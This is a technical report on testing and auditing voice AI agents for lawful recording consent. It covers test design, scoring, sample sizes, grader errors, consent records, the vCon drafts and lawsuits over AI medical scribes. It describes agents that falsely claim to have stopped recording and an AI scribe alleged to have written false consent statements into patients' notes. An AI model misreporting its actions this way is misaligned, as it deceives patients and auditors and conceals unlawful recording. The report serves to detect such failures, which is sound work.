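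Testers should use synthetic voices as the callers, so that they can keep a full recording of every call without needing anyone's consent. Each caller follows a script, hidden from the agent, that sets out when they join, what they have heard and whether they agree to be recorded. The test has to use audio because VoxParity showed that voice agents often act on the words alone.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests phone agents on customers' card accounts, has two features worth copying in consent tests. Every call starts with a fresh copy of the database, so no changes carry over from the previous call, and the grader has access to both what the agent said and what it did. A consent test with that access could catch an agent that says "I've stopped recording" while it is still recording.

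Testers can also check what the vendor keeps. Before giving consent, each caller says an invented word that appears nowhere else, such as "plimfax". If the word later turns up in a transcript, summary or log, the system stored speech without permission. If it doesn't, the vendor may still have transcribed the speech and deleted it, so testers should also monitor where the agent sends audio during the call.

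Every test call must give the agent a lawful way to finish the job, as every task in the copyright test did. If someone refuses to be recorded, Dana can still type notes for the agent to turn into minutes. Without that alternative, the test couldn't distinguish an agent that ignores refusals from one that had no other way to do what Dana asked.

### Four scores

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
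| Seconds recorded without consent | Add up every second in which the recorder was running and someone on the call had not agreed |
| Needless interruptions | Count questions to people whose answers were already clear, and pauses when nobody new had joined |
| False entries in the consent record | Compare each entry with the caller's script |
| Task done | Check whether the user got the minutes, booking or reminder by any lawful method |

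The first score is the number of seconds in the call when the recorder is running and at least one person on the call has not agreed to be recorded.

Suppose Priya joins Dana's meeting at 2:12:00 and the agent pauses the recorder at 2:12:04. Luis objects at 2:20:10 and the recorder stops at 2:20:13. The score is 4 + 3 = 7 seconds, but testers should report the two parts separately. The four seconds were recorded before Priya had agreed to anything, which may already be a violation in a state that requires all-party consent. The three seconds came after Luis withdrew his earlier consent, and any agent needs a moment to understand an objection.

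An agent can do well on any one of these scores and still be useless or dangerous. An agent that never records has no unauthorised seconds, and one that secretly records everything never interrupts. Testers can check the scoring by running two simple programs that behave in these ways alongside the real agents, because the scoring is wrong if either program gets a good overall result.

Combining scores into one number can hide violations. MAC-Bench multiplies task success by compliance, so an agent with 98% success and 90% compliance scores 88.2%, slightly more than one with 88% success and perfect compliance. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which tests the language models inside voice agents, gives half its marks for the task and the rules, and half for the conversation. The two halves are useful separately, but in a combined score, high marks for conversation could offset an unlawful recording. A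 consent test should set a maximum for unauthorised recordings and compare only the agents that stay below it.

### How many calls a test needs

If an agent violates consent on a share *p* of calls, the chance of *n* independent calls without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean calls is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 clean calls can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. For *n* clean calls, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

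| Violations found | Calls needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| One | 93 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| Two | 124 | 628 | About 6,290 |

A 1% limit is not very reassuring for a busy phone line. If the clinic makes 1,000 reminder calls a month, a 1% rate means ten unlawful recordings, or $50,000 a month at California's statutory damages of $5,000 per violation.

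The limit also applies only to the mix of calls in the test. If one caller in ten refuses, 300 typical calls contain about 30 refusals. An agent that handles all 30 correctly could still be recording up to 9.5% of the people who refuse. In the 480-call test, 96 calls have a clear refusal, which lowers the limit for refusals to about 3%. Testers need about 300 calls with refusals to lower it to 1%, and another 300 with late arrivals for the same assurance about those.

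Repeating one script 300 times doesn't produce 300 independent calls. In EU-Agent-Bench's results for one model, treating every run as independent gives a 95% range of 49.5% to 55.9%, and allowing for the similarity between related runs widens it to 44.5% to 60.8%. If repeated consent calls were equally similar, 300 of them would provide about as much evidence as 46 independent ones, and finding no violations would put the upper bound on the violation rate at about 6%. Testers should therefore write more scripts before they add repetitions.

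Testers should also decide the number of calls beforehand. A vendor that fixes each failure and reruns the same calls will eventually get a clean result, but it needs new calls to find out whether the repaired agent is any better. The agent also needs a new test whenever its model or notice changes.

### Errors in the test itself

Simulated callers make mistakes. In *τ-Voice*, two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and blamed the simulated caller for 10% to 21% of them, depending on the group of tasks. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a harder version of the card-account test, discarded 402 calls: 305 in which the caller had left the script, for example by hanging up early, 60 with confirmed wrong verdicts, and 37 lost sessions. Only 36 of the discarded calls had been passes, but keeping those and discarding only the failures would still have inflated the agents' scores.

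Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether someone has consented. *IB-RL* (2026) trained sales agents to get customers to add a business contact on WeChat. Two trained annotators read 200 conversations and judged whether the customer had really agreed. They gave the same answer in 88% of cases, and the simulated customer's own record matched each annotator in 92%.

An 8% disagreement is far too large for a test that must detect a 1% violation rate, so the main test should use only answers that nearly everyone would interpret the same way. Murmurs, sarcasm and half-finished sentences belong in a separate set, where the right response is for the agent to ask again.

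The grader can also miss violations. If it misses one in five, the upper bound on the true rate after 300 calls with no detected violations is about 1.25%, not 1%. Testers can estimate the miss rate by planting known violations. *Testing the Testers* (2025) recommends using human judgment to check how realistic commercial testing platforms' simulated calls are and how accurately the platforms score them.

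### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

The clearest warning about consent records in live systems comes from medicine, where AI notetakers record appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a lawsuit by Jose Saucedo, who had an appointment in July 2025 at a clinic in San Diego's Sharp HealthCare group. He alleges that the clinic recorded it without his consent using Abridge's software, and that he found out only when he read his medical notes.

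The notes allegedly included statements that Saucedo had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* says that the AI appears to have added these statements itself. By his account, when he contacted Sharp, it apologised and confirmed that it had used the tool. He filed a proposed class action in a California state court in late November 2025. KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025) reports that Sharp had been using Abridge since April 2025. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

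These are allegations, but they describe a failure that is easy to reproduce. Most notes by doctors who ask permission will say that the patient agreed. A language model that drafts notes from such examples may write the same sentence after an appointment at which nobody asked, and a fixed template would too. A false entry is worse than a blank one because anyone auditing the clinic's notes would conclude that its consent procedure was working, and a patient who never read the notes would have no reason to complain.

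An agent's own records should not be the only evidence that it followed consent rules. If the same software starts the recorder and writes down that the patient agreed, one mistake can cause a violation and also create false evidence of consent. A clinic can avoid this by barring the model from writing about consent. Separate software would fill in that line of the notes from the consent record, and leave it blank if the record is empty.

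Other patients have sued over the use of Abridge. In April 2026, three patients sued two California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the providers recorded medical conversations without "meaningful, informed consent". *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that the hospital let Abridge take recordings away to improve Abridge's products, according to Van Alstin in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

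Patients may also find it hard to get the audio that would show whether anyone asked for their consent. The American Medical Association reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a Washington judge compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes and held that patients have no right to it. If other courts agree, the organisation that made the recording might not have to share the main evidence in a dispute over consent.

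### What a consent record should hold

A useful consent record shows who heard what, what they agreed to and when the recorder ran. Each entry should come from the part of the system that can observe the fact directly. The record for the clinic's reminder call to Priya might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Caller at the number ending 0142, who gave the name Priya | The phone system for the number, the agent for the name |
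| Notice | Version 7, in English, finished playing at 10:02:11 | The audio player |
| Question | Permission to record for the clinic's files, with no AI training | The approved script |
| Answer | Pressed 1 at 10:02:21 | The telephone keypad |
| Recorder | On at 10:02:22, off at 10:04:22 | The recorder |
| Reason for stopping | Second voice | The voice detector |

The record needs to include which version of the notice was used, because the clinic may later change the wording. It needs a separate answer for each purpose, since Priya might agree to be recorded but refuse to let Larkline train its AI on the recording. It also needs an entry when she refuses to be recorded, so that an auditor can check that the recorder stayed off.

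If Larkline runs every part of this system, the entries aren't fully independent. The clinic could have the phone company's log and the recorder's log copied to its own storage during the call, so that Larkline can't change the copies later. The clinic could then check the logs for conflicts, such as a recording that started before the notice finished.

*Anumati* (2026), a proposal for consent between AI agents, links each consent record to the one before it. An accepted policy can stop being valid when the policy changes, and an agent can accept some terms while disputing others. If each entry also contained a digital fingerprint of the previous one, an auditor could detect a later deletion. But the chain would still preserve an entry that was false from the start, such as an agent's record that "Priya agreed" when she had said nothing.

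### Proving consent without recording it first

The most convincing proof of consent is a recording of someone saying yes, but making that recording may require consent. A logged key press or click avoids this problem, and Priya can confirm the consent aloud once the recorder is on.

If someone can only answer by voice, the software that checks the answer can store its result and confidence, then discard the audio. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), which covers AI agents that act on what they hear, recommends audit logs that hold scores instead of raw audio. It also recommends making these judgments on the user's device and discarding speech that wasn't meant for the agent. A log entry of "yes, 99.7%" is weaker evidence than a key press, because nobody can listen again to check whether the software was right. An auditor can still use the log to find every call on which the agent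 went ahead with a low score.

If the clinic has permission to text Priya, it could also send her a short message after the call, saying that she agreed to a recording and explaining how to have it deleted. She might notice an error that wouldn't appear in any log, such as her partner having pressed the key. Not everyone reads such messages, so the lack of a reply would be very weak evidence that she consented.

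### vCon

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing vCon, a common file format for conversations. *The JSON format for vCon* (Petrie, 2026) describes a file with sections for the participants, the conversation, any analysis of it and attachments. Companies can sign the file so that others can detect changes. The format has no consent field of its own.

*Voice Conversation (vCon) Consent Attachment* (McCarthy-Howe and Lasker, 2025) proposed adding consent as an attachment, but the proposal expired in January 2026. *vCon Lawful Basis* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposed a broader version that covers all six legal bases in the GDPR. It was an individual's draft and expired on December 1, 2026, so companies can borrow from it but can't treat it as a standard.

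The later draft has much of what an auditor would want. It records whether the person allowed or refused each purpose, when they did so, when the permission expires and what proves it. In its example, someone agrees to recording and transcription but refuses sentiment analysis. When several answers apply, software must follow the most restrictive one, and it must not process the conversation if it finds no valid permission. The draft also requires protection against copying a genuine consent from one conversation into another.

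Its example shows how easily recording can start before consent. The proof of consent is the sentence "Yes, I consent to recording this call", spoken 1 minute and 23 seconds into the conversation in the file. If the recorder had been running from the start and nobody had agreed earlier, the same evidence would show that the first 83 seconds were recorded without consent.

A smaller flaw is that the draft numbers participants from 0 but also tells software to enter 0 when a permission belongs to no particular participant. An auditor who finds a 0 can't tell whether the first participant agreed or the permission isn't tied to anyone in particular. A company that adopts the format should require a named participant for every consent.

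A companion draft on the IETF's website says that when someone revokes consent, everyone who has received the file must coordinate its deletion. The clinic needs to know who received the file for this to work, so the consent record should also list every transfer.

### Choosing which calls to review

Software can check the timing of every call without analysing the audio. It compares when recording started with when the agent received the last consent answer it needed, and flags any call where recording started first. This finds recordings that started too early and late arrivals whom the agent failed to ask, but not answers that the system misheard.

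Some checks require people to listen to the calls. Supervisors typically review less than 5% of a contact centre's calls (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*). A small random sample can easily miss a rare problem. If the consent record is wrong for 20 of a clinic's 10,000 recorded calls, a random sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of containing none of the 20.

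Reviewers can find more errors by checking calls where errors are likely. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are among 500 calls with a warning sign, such as a second voice, an unclear first answer, a transfer or a later complaint. Listening to 300 of those 500 calls would find about nine errors on average. The clinic still needs a random sample of all calls to estimate how common errors are overall.

A recorder that works properly starts only after the person consents, so the original "yes" isn't on the recording. The most useful part to review is therefore the half-minute after the agent says "We're recording now," when someone who had refused or hadn't understood the question may well say so.

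Calls on which people refused to be recorded should have no audio to review, so auditors can test these by taking part themselves. They could add their own numbers to the clinic's call list, refuse to be recorded, say an invented word and then search Larkline's storage for it. Twenty-five such calls a month would make 300 in a year. If none showed a violation and the agent hadn't changed, the violation rate on refusals would probably be no higher than about 1%. The auditors should vary what they say, and nobody should tell the vendor which numbers are theirs.

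### How far to trust automated reviewers

Language models can review every transcript, but irrelevant details can change their verdicts. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the call-analysis company Observe.AI had 18 models answer questions about 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, including the employee's name, job title and manner of speaking. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the yes-or-no answers flipped. Telling the models about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of answers. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

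The study was about human employees, but past results could influence a review of an AI agent in the same way. A reviewer told that the agent passed its last ten audits may be more likely to pass it again, so the clinic should withhold that record from the reviewer. The clinic can also run the same test on its reviewer by changing the caller's name or accent markers in a transcript and checking whether the verdict on consent changes.

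A reviewer that reads only transcripts will miss the same things as an agent that does. If the transcription software left out Priya's partner, the reviewer won't know that a second person needed to agree. Transcripts can also put events in the wrong order. *VAmoS Part Deux* found that some automated verdicts were wrong because tool results were missing or events were out of order. The result of a consent audit depends on whether the answer came before the recording started, and ordinary code that reads the recorder's clock can check this more reliably than a language model.

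Even an accurate reviewer will raise many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of the 20 bad calls among the clinic's 10,000, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 517 calls, of which only 18 are real violations. Listening to 517 calls is still much less work than listening to all 10,000, so the reviewer is useful for deciding which calls people should hear first. But the clinic shouldn't report the share of calls flagged, about 5%, as its violation rate, which is actually 0.2%.

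Amity's own scores missed defects, which is a reason to have a separate author write the reviewer's checklist, based on the law and the clinic's promises instead of the agent's instructions.
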